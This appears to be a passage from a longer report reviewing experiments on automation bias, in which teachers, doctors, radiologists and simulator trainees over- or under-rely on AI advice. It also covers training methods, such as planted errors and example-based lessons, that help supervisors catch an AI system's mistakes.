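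In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student exercise already marked 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. The exercise deserved either 8 or 2, so the mark was three points too harsh or too lenient. A list beside the exercise showed which of its five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair mark. The experiment therefore tested their willingness to overrule a mark more than their ability to see that it was wrong.

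When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the harsh one, and 1.58 points away if they thought an AI had. The difference is 0.20 points, or about 14% of the colleague figure. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, Goulas and colleagues put it at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A combined analysis did find that the harsh and lenient cases differed.

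These teachers corrected the AI too little, so the experiment is evidence of over-reliance. It also shows how to detect deference to AI without asking people for an answer before they see the AI's. Teachers in both groups moved only about halfway from the harsh mark to the fair one, so it seems that anyone's mark would have influenced them. Only the extra error under the AI label is attributable to AI. A questionnaire would have been misleading, because the teachers were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all (−1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5).

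Better evidence that participants corrected the system needlessly comes from the first ten heart sounds, when it was right nine times. Anyone who followed it blindly would have scored 90%, but participants averaged 81%, or nearly two mistakes each. At most one of those mistakes could have come from following the system's single error. The rest came from trusting the system too little and rejecting correct advice, which participants must have done in at least one case in eleven, even though they later over-trusted the system when it was broken.

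Radiologists make a related mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence. A radiologist and an AI looking at the same image may be misled by the same feature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent tests. Someone who ignores this will be too sure when the AI agrees with her, even if she gives it too little weight when it disagrees, and a single score for trust would hide both errors.

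Sánchez describes a trial of open-ended diagnosis in which doctors with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. The doctors may have rejected its good suggestions or never asked for them, but the scores alone don't show which. Researchers have looked for under-reliance less often than over-reliance. Of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance.

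### Hard cases

#### Following wrong advice after a full check

Suppose a navigator reads the radar, looks out of the window, works out which ships must give way, and then approves the system's plan, which turns out to be bad. By most formulas she has over-relied on the system, even though she looked for evidence herself and so showed neither automation bias nor complacency.

The examiner should first test how people handle the same encounter without the system's plan. If most of them also miss the danger, the encounter is hard, and the navigator needs better knowledge of the task or a better display. Many of the questions Xu and colleagues used were hard in this way. If nearly everyone sees the danger without the plan, as Skitka's unaided students did with the events their classmates missed, the plan probably misled the navigator.

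A plan can influence a navigator's judgment even when she checks everything, because a person who already has an answer in mind may read the evidence to fit it. An ambiguous radar echo looks harmless if the plan treats it as harmless, and a record of where she looked would still show an exemplary check. To detect this influence, the examiner can give similar navigators the same traffic with a different plan and ask them what the echo is. If their answers depend on the plan, the plan is affecting how they interpret the evidence, and telling them to check more carefully may not help.

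#### Accepting a system that is nearly always right

Suppose a system makes one bad decision in 1,000 and the supervisor accepts every decision without checking. This could be over-trust or a sensible use of her time. Raees and Papangelis cite research in which people relied on AI less carelessly when a mistake would be embarrassing, such as sending an unprofessional email to a boss, than when little depended on the answer. To some extent, then, people already weigh the effort of checking against the stakes.

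Checking a decision is worthwhile if:

q × s × H > C + (1 − q) × f × U

Here q is the probability that the decision is bad, s is the chance that a check leads her to correct it, and H is the harm this prevents. C is the cost of the check, f is the chance that she wrongly overrules a sound decision after checking it, and U is the resulting harm.

Suppose one in 1,000 of an AI system's decisions is bad. A supervisor takes five minutes to check a decision, catches 80% of the bad ones, and wrongly overrules 1% of the sound ones, losing an hour each time. Checking every decision is then worthwhile only if a bad one would do damage equivalent to at least 117 hours of work. A typing error in an internal report rarely does that much, but a collision at sea does far more.

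A supervisor who correctly believes that the system is right 99.9% of the time does not over-trust it. She may still be complacent if the stakes call for checks that she doesn't make. If she accepts everything, her employer also gets nothing from her supervision, because all the system's errors go through. If the checks aren't worth the time they take, the job doesn't need a supervisor for those decisions.

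Her belief can also go out of date. Participants in the heart-sound trial had good reason to rely on a system described as 96% accurate, and at first it was nearly that good. The same reliance became over-trust as the system deteriorated. Someone who never checks can't notice such a change, but even occasional checks can reveal it. If she examines one decision in 20 and catches 80% of the errors she examines, she will find an error after about 50 decisions, on average, once half of the system's decisions are bad. At the original rate of one error in 1,000 decisions, she would find one about every 25,000 decisions, so occasional checks offer almost no protection against rare errors.

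An examiner can test for over-trust directly by asking the supervisor how likely each of the system's decisions is to be bad, then comparing her answers with how often such decisions are bad. The examiner should make this comparison separately for different conditions. If 10% of the system's plans are bad in fog and she puts the risk at 1%, she over-trusts it in fog, even if her estimate for the whole year is right.

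## Whether practising on AI errors reduces over-trust

An instructor can warn trainees that an AI system makes mistakes, or can plant mistakes in their practice so that they see it fail. A warning is easier to give but may not be enough. The students in Skitka's flight simulation knew their aid could fail but still followed about two-thirds of its wrong recommendations. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran a series of experiments to test whether experiencing errors in practice works better than a warning.

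### The life-support simulation

The Berlin participants were engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. The program, AutoCAMS, automatically kept the cabin's oxygen, pressure, temperature and carbon dioxide within limits. Occasionally a part such as a valve or sensor broke. An automated aid then raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. If the diagnosis was right, the repair took 60 seconds to work.

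The aid could fail by giving no warning when something broke, which could lead to an omission error, or by naming the wrong fault, which could lead to a commission error. Students could catch both failures by checking tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the past few minutes, which they could access independently of the aid. But each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, and disappeared again after ten seconds. Students also had to divide their attention with two side tasks, writing down a reading every minute and clicking on a symbol whenever it appeared.

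Because students had to click to see anything, the researchers could count their checks. They used two measures:

- Information requests per minute, counted over the two minutes before a fault, while the aid showed no alarm. A low number indicates complacency about the alarm.
- The share of relevant readings that a student opened after an alarm and before ordering the repair. If four readings bear on a diagnosis and she opens three, her score is 0.75. A low score indicates complacency about the diagnosis.

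### Training with missed faults

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, recruited 24 students and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand, then learned to use the diagnostic aid in a second session. The experimenters told all of them that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it.

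Each student then practised on ten faults. For half the students, the aid missed two of the ten. These students recorded every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute block how well they had done, so they learned of any they had overlooked. For the other students, the aid handled all ten faults correctly, so they had only the warning.

The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

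| | Warned and met missed faults | Warned only |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests per minute with no alarm | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault in time | 18% | 80% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault in time | 18% | 22% |
| Relevant readings opened before a repair | About 60% | About 60% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Practice with missed faults made students watch the system more closely when no alarm was showing, and far more of them noticed the first fault that the aid missed. The reported percentages correspond to two of 11 students failing to notice that fault after this practice and eight of ten without it, so a few students are apparently missing from the counts. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for the share who failed to notice the fault are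 2% to 52% with this practice and 44% to 97% without it.

The difference had almost disappeared by the second missed fault. By then, the students who had only been warned had experienced a miss during the test, and Bahner and colleagues take their improvement as further evidence that direct experience works. If so, the training helped mainly by making the first miss happen in practice rather than on a real ship, where it might lead to a collision.

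The same result creates a problem for examiners, because a test with several planted errors also trains the people who take it. Someone who catches the third error may have learned from the first two to look for more. An examiner who wants to know how a supervisor would respond to a rare failure should report responses to the first planted error separately.

Training with missed faults had no measurable effect on whether students were misled by the wrong diagnosis. Of the 23 students, 17 were misled. Most of those 17 had skipped some of the relevant readings, but about a fifth had opened all of them.

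How much students checked earlier was a good guide to who would be misled. Over the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. An instructor could therefore spot some at-risk trainees before the system made any errors. But students who accepted the wrong diagnosis were no more likely than the others to have overlooked a fault the aid had missed, so the two kinds of error need separate scores.

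### Training with false diagnoses

In a companion study with the same kind of simulation, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some students to false diagnoses during training instead of missed faults. In the test, these students checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that it might fail, but they did not watch the system more closely between alarms.

The two studies therefore have opposite results, and each result matches the error that students had practised on. Students seem to have learned that one function of the aid was unreliable without concluding that the rest was too. That is sensible if the alarm and the diagnosis fail independently, but it leaves a supervisor unprepared for failures the training left out. For example, a navigator who practised with a system that overlooks small boats may watch the radar more carefully and still approve a turn that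 breaks the collision regulations.

Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover every function of the system and how each can fail. For the self-steering ship, a trainee would need to experience at least an alert that fails to sound, an undetected vessel and a bad manoeuvre around detected vessels.

The evidence that training is this specific is only suggestive. The missed-fault experiment had about a dozen students in each group, so it could easily have failed to detect even a halving of the number who accepted the wrong diagnosis. The finding that false diagnoses did not improve monitoring came from an exploratory analysis rather than a planned test. But both studies show the same pattern, which makes the conclusion more credible than either study would alone.

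### One early failure and many successes

A larger experiment tested whether people forget the lesson as the system goes on working well. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, trained 88 students over two days and admitted only those who passed a test of finding faults by hand. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start. Any who accepted it would have found out that it was wrong, because the alarm stayed red until they ordered the right repair. The aid then gave each student either five or 20 correct diagnoses, and a wrong one at the end of the experiment.

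The table shows how many students accepted the final wrong diagnosis, out of 22 in each group:

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 | 3 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 | 2 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

A single early failure was followed by a much lower error rate. The early failure was the same kind of error as the one at the end, so the result fits the view that practice protects against the errors practised. The evidence is only moderately strong. If the early failure made no difference, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about one in 20 by an exact test.

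The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference, although Reichenbach and colleagues had expected a larger number to make students careless. In their account, each piece of good advice raises trust and makes checking seem less worthwhile, while each failure lowers trust and makes people check more. In their results, one failure had a much larger effect than one success.

Students' trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Over the same period, students who had seen the failure kept opening 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for students who had not. Someone judging the training by a trust questionnaire would have concluded that it was wearing off, even though the students' checking had hardly changed.

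The Berlin results support Bainbridge's prediction that deliberate failures would make supervisors trust a system less, but their trust later recovered and they kept checking more carefully. Her objection is therefore not a strong reason to avoid planted errors, at least in a simulator. But the whole session lasted about two hours, so it did not test whether people would still be checking a month later.

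### Looking at a reading without taking it in

Some students opened every reading they needed and accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis anyway, though each reading was evidence against it. To investigate this, Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation after the final decision and asked students what they had seen. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped a necessary reading. The other five had opened them all, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, when it was much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Of the 77 who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

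*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports similar behaviour in a separate group of 56 students. Fourteen worked without an aid, and 13 of them identified the critical fault correctly. The other 42 had one of three versions of the aid, which gave the same diagnosis but did different amounts of the repair work. When the diagnosis was wrong, 18 of the 42 accepted it, with no significant difference between the versions.

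Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading needed to expose the mistake. The students who caught it spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because they noticed that something did not fit. The students who missed it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing" and suggest that these students kept checking out of routine but had stopped paying attention to what they saw.

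The students may instead have noticed the conflict and decided to believe the aid. The time they took makes this less likely, since people usually pause when they notice a contradiction. The interviews in the 88-student experiment also suggest inattention, although they cannot fully distinguish students who never noticed the conflict from those who noticed it and forgot.

A log of clicks or eye movements therefore overstates how well a supervisor is checking, unless it also records how long she spends on each source. For the same reason, teaching trainees a checklist may only teach them to complete it. An instructor could ask them to predict what a reading should be if the system is right before they open it. A trainee who has predicted a normal nitrogen flow has a reason to notice a low one. The Berlin researchers did not test this exercise.

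### The claim that training cannot prevent automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey's June 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That leaves open the possibility that training reduces it. Manzey also worked on the Berlin experiments, so the review and the experiments do not come from rival research groups.

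The Berlin results are consistent with the review's claim if it means that training cannot eliminate over-trust, but contradict it if it means that training makes no difference. Two of the 11 students who had practised with missed faults still overlooked one, and two of the 44 who had met a false diagnosis accepted another. The review's other conclusion, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, also fits the Berlin findings. Ordinary practice with a reliable system gives people no failures to learn from, and they may learn from each success to check less.

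A second flight-simulation experiment in Skitka's report to NASA is relevant to the claim about instructions. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs, making 96 crews, and received one of three kinds of training. The first group learned that they could check the aid's recommendations against the gauges and map, while the second learned that they had to. The third group also learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared beside every recommendation.

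The aid gave six wrong recommendations and failed to announce six events. Crews followed the following number of wrong recommendations on average:

| Training | Wrong recommendations followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| "You can check" | 3.84 |
| "You must check" | 3.31 |
| Taught about the two errors and told to check | 2.59 |

Teaching students about the errors cut the number of wrong recommendations they followed by about a third compared with the ordinary instructions. Skitka reports that the taught group also did significantly better than the group told that they must check, but this is less certain from the published averages and spreads. If each kind of training had 32 crews, the gap is only about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The gap between the taught group and the "you can check" group is much more convincing, at about three standard errors.

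Neither the on-screen prompt nor a second crew member made a difference. No kind of training reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), a journal article on crews and individuals, reports the same pattern.

This may be because the two errors require different kinds of checking. To avoid a commission error, a person has to check each recommendation when the aid makes it, and a lecture can teach that rule. Avoiding an omission error requires her to keep looking while nothing seems to be happening, and knowing this does not keep her attention from drifting to other tasks.

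The case for practice is strongest for faults that the system misses. In Berlin, students who had met such faults during practice monitored the system more closely and overlooked fewer of them, whereas Skitka's instructions had no effect on this kind of error. But the two experiments used different tasks, and neither compared practice alone with instruction alone. All the Berlin students had heard a warning, so their results show what practice adds to a warning, but not that the warning itself had no effect.

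Skitka's results suggest that some instruction helps. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, an experiment on biased medical advice, also found a benefit from warnings. Explaining specifically how people go wrong can reduce commission errors, but many people still rely too much on a system when told only that it is imperfect.

### Doctors who had taken a course on AI

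*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial in Pakistan that tested whether doctors would still follow bad advice from a language model after a 20-hour course on using such models. The course covered what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and their usual reference materials. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

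According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, both in the group with error-free advice and in the group with some faulty advice. Three physicians who did not know each participant's group scored the answers for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with some faulty advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with some faulty advice.

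The averages probably understate the effect of faulty advice, because half of the advice given to the second group was sound. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, physicians in that group scored about 28 points lower on those cases.

Over-trust may not explain all of that difference. The comparison group received correct advice on every case, which may have raised their scores above what they could have achieved alone. A physician who recognised a faulty recommendation and ignored it would still have had less help than one who received correct advice. A third group with no AI would show how much of the gap came from being misled and how much from lacking correct advice.

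The trial also can't show whether the course worked, because everyone had taken it. Physicians without it might have done just as badly or much worse. The trial does show that the quality of the AI's advice still affected how well physicians did after 20 hours of teaching that included critical evaluation. Employers should not treat a certificate from such a course as evidence that someone will catch the system's mistakes.

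Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tried giving doctors help while they were making decisions. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Again, three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. Each accuracy rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

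Physicians given both a general accuracy figure and a case-by-case rating scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The study gave the two cues together, so it cannot show which helped. The rating seems more likely to have helped, because a general accuracy figure doesn't indicate which three recommendations are wrong.

Cues like these may improve decisions without improving the supervisor's own ability to find errors. They also give her another system she can over-trust. If the three models share the mistake in the diagnosis they are rating, the light will be green, and a doctor who has learned to check only diagnoses with red lights will accept it. A test of the cues should therefore include cases where the rating is wrong.

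Some medical schools are trying to combine teaching with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. To find out what the practice adds, an instructor would have to test both these students and others who attended only the lecture on new cases in which the chatbot is sometimes wrong.

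### Better judgement or more suspicion

Practising on AI errors could help supervisors tell good advice from bad, or it could make them reject more advice, good and bad. They would catch more errors either way, but in the second case they would also reject more good advice.

Suppose a trainee rejects 50% of the wrong diagnoses she sees and 5% of the correct ones. After training, she rejects 80% of the wrong ones. The table uses measures from signal detection theory to show two ways this could happen. It also shows how many correct diagnoses she would reject if the system gave 990 correct and ten wrong.

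| | Wrong diagnoses rejected | Right diagnoses rejected | d′ | c | Correct diagnoses rejected, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 | About 50 |
| After, with better judgement | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 | About 50 |
| After, with more suspicion | 80% | 21% | 1.65 | −0.02 | About 208 |

In both cases, she catches three more of the ten wrong diagnoses. Better judgement lets her do this without rejecting any more correct ones, whereas more suspicion leads her to reject about 158 more. An instructor could have made her more suspicious in the same way by telling her to be stricter.

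The experiments do not show whether practice made students reject correct diagnoses more often. Bahner and colleagues did not measure such rejections, and Reichenbach and colleagues report only how many students accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end. General distrust of the aid should have made students check everything more carefully. In both training studies, they checked only the function that had failed. This is evidence against general distrust, but students may still have distrusted that function too much.

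Checking a system's diagnoses more often is also different from rejecting them more often. In the life-support simulation, the readings plainly contradicted a wrong diagnosis, so a suspicious student could check whether it was right with a few clicks. This may also add little time, since Reichenbach and colleagues found no significant difference in how long the two groups took to decide.

In other jobs, checking the system's advice may not show whether it is right. A radiologist who looks again at an ambiguous shadow may still be unsure, and an officer with a minute left may have to decide before she has understood the traffic. If practice has made them more suspicious of the system, they are likely to reject good advice more often. That can be dangerous, as it was in the fifth Storfjorden encounter. The Berlin results are therefore most relevant to jobs in which supervisors can quickly verify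 what the system proposes.

### Planting errors in practice

The experiments suggest that trainees need to learn of every planted error, including the ones they miss. Someone who accepts a wrong diagnosis and never finds out will think the system was right again, which gives her another reason to skip the next check. The Berlin students learned of their mistakes from the experimenter's feedback or from an alarm that stayed red. Where the consequences take months to appear, as in medicine, the instructor has to reveal the error straight after the case.

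The feedback should also explain how the trainee could have recognised the error. If she is told only that the system was wrong, she has a reason to be suspicious but doesn't learn to look for signs like the low nitrogen flow. She needs similar feedback when she rejects sound advice, because otherwise the exercise rewards her for objecting to everything.

The instructor should mix errors with sound advice and vary both, so that trainees cannot succeed by memorising one suspicious case. The errors need not be very common. In the larger Berlin experiment, one false diagnosis among 21 or fewer was apparently enough to change behaviour. Trainees who must learn to recognise many different failures will need more examples.

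In a convincing test of such training, two groups would receive the same warning and the same amount of practice, but only one group's practice would include planted errors. Both groups would then supervise the system on new cases, including some with kinds of error that neither had practised on. Researchers would count the errors each person caught and the sound decisions they overruled. If each person met only one critical error, and training cut the share who missed it from 20% to 5%, the study would need about 75 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas the first Berlin experiment had about 12 in each.

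## Learning where the AI fails, and keeping the skill

The Berlin students checked more carefully the function that had failed during practice, but not the functions that had worked. A supervisor therefore needs to understand which cases her particular system gets wrong, so that she can check those closely and spend less time on the rest. Researchers call this understanding a mental model of the system.

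Experience alone may not teach people where an AI fails. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, a 2026 paper, participants who received no feedback were harder to persuade when an assistant made false claims than when it made true ones. Yet by the final trial they trusted the unhelpful assistant as much as others trusted the helpful one. The paper suggests that people may need outside confirmation of an error before they trust the system less, and they seldom get that confirmation at work.

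People may also learn how often a system fails without learning where, which leaves them unable to decide which outputs to check. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people use an AI tool to generate diagrams, with error rates of 10%, 30% or 50%. People who saw more errors used the tool less, but whether the errors came on easy or hard tasks had no significant effect on how much they used it.

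### Teaching from examples

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, developed a way to teach the pattern directly. With some later refinements, it works as follows:

1. Collect cases with known answers, and record how accurate people and the AI are on each.
2. Find regions, meaning groups of similar cases in which either people or the AI do clearly better.
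3. Choose the example whose lesson would most improve the trainee's decisions, then the one that would add most to the first, and so on.
4. Let the trainee decide the case.
5. Show her the right answer, the AI's answer, and whether she should have relied on the AI.
6. Show her similar cases, including some just outside the region, so that she can see where the lesson stops applying.
7. State the rule, or ask her to write it.

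The method assumes that a trainee who meets a new case recalls similar examples and follows the lesson that most of them taught, giving closer matches more weight. If she recalls no similar examples, she relies on the habits she had before training. If she never applies a lesson to a case where it is wrong, choosing examples one at a time achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the improvement possible with the best set of the same size.

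Suppose a trainee uses a tool that reports whether a road photograph contains a traffic light. These imaginary figures show how often she and the tool are right:

| Photographs | Tool | Trainee alone |
|---|---|---|
| 600 taken on dry days | 95% | 85% |
| 200 taken on rainy days | 95% | 85% |
| 200 taken at night | 50% | 80% |

In her first lesson, a trainee looks at a photograph of a dark road. The tool reports no traffic light, and she agrees. The instructor shows her the light they both missed, then more night photographs with the tool's results, and finally a few taken at dusk, which the tool got right. She writes a note to decide for herself after dark.

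She would be right 86% of the time if she always followed the tool, and 84% if she always ignored it. With her rule, she is right 92% of the time, but that depends on how she words it. If she writes "in bad light or bad weather", she also overrules the tool on rainy days, when it is better than she is, and her accuracy falls to 90%. If she writes "on motorways at night" and only half of the night photographs show motorways, her accuracy falls to 89%.

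The rule depends on her own accuracy as well as the tool's. If she were right only 40% of the time at night, deciding for herself would lead to more mistakes, and she would need a better camera or a colleague's help.

#### What the experiments found

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag tested their method on 150 online workers, who could answer questions about Wikipedia passages themselves or press a button to let an AI answer. The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. One group of 50 practised on nine examples chosen by the method, and another practised on examples chosen by a rival method. The third group did not practise but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

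The taught group scored 58.2 and the untaught group 57.6, on a scale where 100 means the wording matches the correct answer exactly. The taught group did better on the questions they answered themselves (67.6 against 57.6) but worse on those they left to the AI (50.7 against 57.8). The comparison favours the untaught group, because only they could see the AI's answers.

Half of the taught group wrote the right lessons, and they scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest. Some of that gap may exist because people who are good at spotting the pattern also answer questions well. Of the other 25 workers, 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. The mathematical guarantee assumes that trainees generalise correctly, and many of these workers did not.

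Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, therefore had a language model write the rules. One of their illustrations is a rule to ignore the AI on a "highway during the night". They tested the lessons with a real image-recognition model that looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs, with about 50 people in each condition:

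| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| Person alone | 78.5% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% |
| Person with AI, after practice and feedback without stated rules | 80.4% |
| Person with AI, after practice, feedback and stated rules | 82.6% |

The full lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points compared with having the AI without lessons, a statistically significant gain. They raised it by only 2.2 points compared with practice and feedback alone, little more than one standard error. The experiment is good evidence that the full lessons help, but weak evidence that the rules in them cause the improvement.

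The same method did not help people answering exam questions with GPT-3.5-turbo. They were right 75.0% of the time without lessons and 74.4% with them. One rule given to participants was that the AI was often wrong on topics such as algebra, biology, public relations and statistics, a list too varied to remember or apply. People working alone were right only 52.8% of the time, so even someone who knew the AI was likely to be wrong often had no better answer.

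Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons had failed. They judged whether a pattern was worth teaching by two measures:

- Coverage = the AI's errors within the pattern / all the AI's errors
- Error ratio = wrong answers within the pattern / right answers within the pattern

In the traffic-light example, the tool makes 140 errors, 100 of them at night, so the night pattern has a coverage of 71%. Its error ratio is 100/100 = 1, well above Stringham and colleagues' threshold of 0.5.

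They found that language models did have patterns worth teaching, but that automatic methods were unreliable at finding them. The 2023 method did not accurately recover the known patterns. In their user study, teaching helped people anticipate when the AI would fail but did not make their final answers more accurate. Anticipating a failure is still useful to a supervisor, because she can stop the system or call an expert even if she cannot solve the problem.

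Inaccurate teaching material may be a serious obstacle to learning. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants practised predicting an AI's decisions over 20 trials with feedback. Those who saw fully correct explanations were predicting better than chance by the seventh trial. Groups whose explanations were 85%, 70% or 55% correct never clearly did better than chance. The explanations covered individual decisions rather than the AI's general weaknesses, but instructors should still check any rule about those weaknesses against fresh cases before teaching it. They should also be wary of examples picked by the system's supplier, because a flattering selection would teach people to rely on the system too much.

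Written descriptions of an AI can complement practice with it. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 people who read about an AI teammate, trained alongside it or did neither before a simulated surveillance mission. Those who read about the AI adopted good strategies fastest but became too cautious to score highly. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation with structured practice and free exploration.

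### Whether a supervisor must first do the task by hand

A supervisor has to know the task well enough to recognise a bad decision, but it is less clear whether she also has to be able to do it by hand.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues investigated this with drones in *The Impact of Different Levels of Autonomy and Training*. Duke University's *Experimental Overview* describes the plan for what appears to be the same experiment, with 36 participants in three groups. One group learned to fly with joysticks and used them in the test. Another learned only to set waypoints on a map, which the drone followed automatically. The third learned both methods but used waypoints in the test.

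In the test, participants flew through a damaged reactor building to read a control panel. An explosion then changed the building, so they had to find another way out. The researchers expected joystick training to help at this point, even for people flying by waypoints.

A thesis by one of the researchers, *The Impact of Skill-based Training Across Different Levels of Autonomy* (Kim, 2018), reports that the group trained only on waypoints did better than the joystick group, as expected, but the group trained on both did surprisingly badly. Kim concluded that additional training can degrade existing skills. People trained on both may have confused the two ways of controlling the drone, although with about a dozen people in each group, the result could also be due to chance.

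Nobody in the planned test had to switch from waypoints to joysticks in mid-flight, which is when manual skill would matter most. The result is a reason to doubt that manual training makes people better at supervising in general, but it doesn't justify ending ship-handling training for navigators who may have to take the helm.

A companion drone study found another possible drawback. In *The Impact of Increasing Autonomy on Training Requirements*, Cummings, Huang and colleagues (2019) had people search for targets, in some conditions with software that was occasionally wrong. Novices who had manual-skills training and used the software misclassified more targets. More experienced operators made significantly fewer mistakes when the software erred. Experience may have taught them something a short course did not, but people who stay in such work may also have been better at it from the start.

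Understanding the system may matter more than operating it by hand. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019), by Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, reports interviews with 29 soldiers who operated, taught or evaluated the US Army's Patriot missile-defence system. The soldiers ranked eight problems by how much they could damage a mission, with 8 the most damaging. An incomplete understanding of how the system works had the highest average rank, 6.9. Automation bias averaged only 3.0, although the most experienced soldiers warned that crews could still rely on the system too much.

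The soldiers said that learning to interpret the system's behaviour took a great deal of training beyond certification. Much of their knowledge came from studying the system themselves on deployment. Drzymala and colleagues recommend teaching why the system does something as well as which settings to change. Their interviews show what crews believe they need, but the researchers did not test whether such teaching reduces errors.

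How much manual skill a supervisor needs depends on how she intervenes. If she only rejects a plan and asks for another, she has to judge plans. A supervisor who takes control also has to handle the ship, and she should practise switching from watching the system to steering.

### Matching difficulty to the learner

Trainees learn at different speeds, so a fixed set of exercises will bore some and overwhelm others. Adaptive training adjusts the exercises to each person's performance. Dutta and Louis built a simulator that does this for the collision regulations (*Adaptive Training for Nautical Rules of the Road*, 2026).

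The student looks at the traffic, identifies the ship that poses a risk, and reports its position and movement, the rule that applies and the right course of action. The program combines 16 parts of this report into a score, S, between 0 and 1. It then sets the difficulty of the next scenario, δ, which also runs from 0 to 1:

δ(next) = δ(current) + 0.05 × S

Every student starts at a difficulty, δ, of 0.2. A student who scores 0.8 each time reaches 0.4 after five scenarios, while one who scores 0.4 each time takes ten. As δ rises, the scenarios have more ships and less time before the closest approach, and eventually they take place in the dark, when the student has to read other ships' lights. At 0.4, there are about 15 ships, the time is two in the afternoon, and the dangerous ship is eight minutes from its closest approach.

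This formula never makes the exercises easier. A student who gets most things wrong still moves up, only more slowly. Dutta and Louis plan to let difficulty fall as well. One simple way would be to set a target score, such as 0.75, and use:

δ(next) = δ(current) + 0.2 × (S − 0.75)

A score of 0.95 would then raise the difficulty by 0.04, and a score of 0.5 would lower it by 0.05.

In the experiment, 15 students used the adaptive trainer and 15 used a version with fixed difficulty. The adaptive group's average score rose from 57.1% to 74.3%, while the other group's went from 62.3% to 61.4%. Only the adaptive group became faster.

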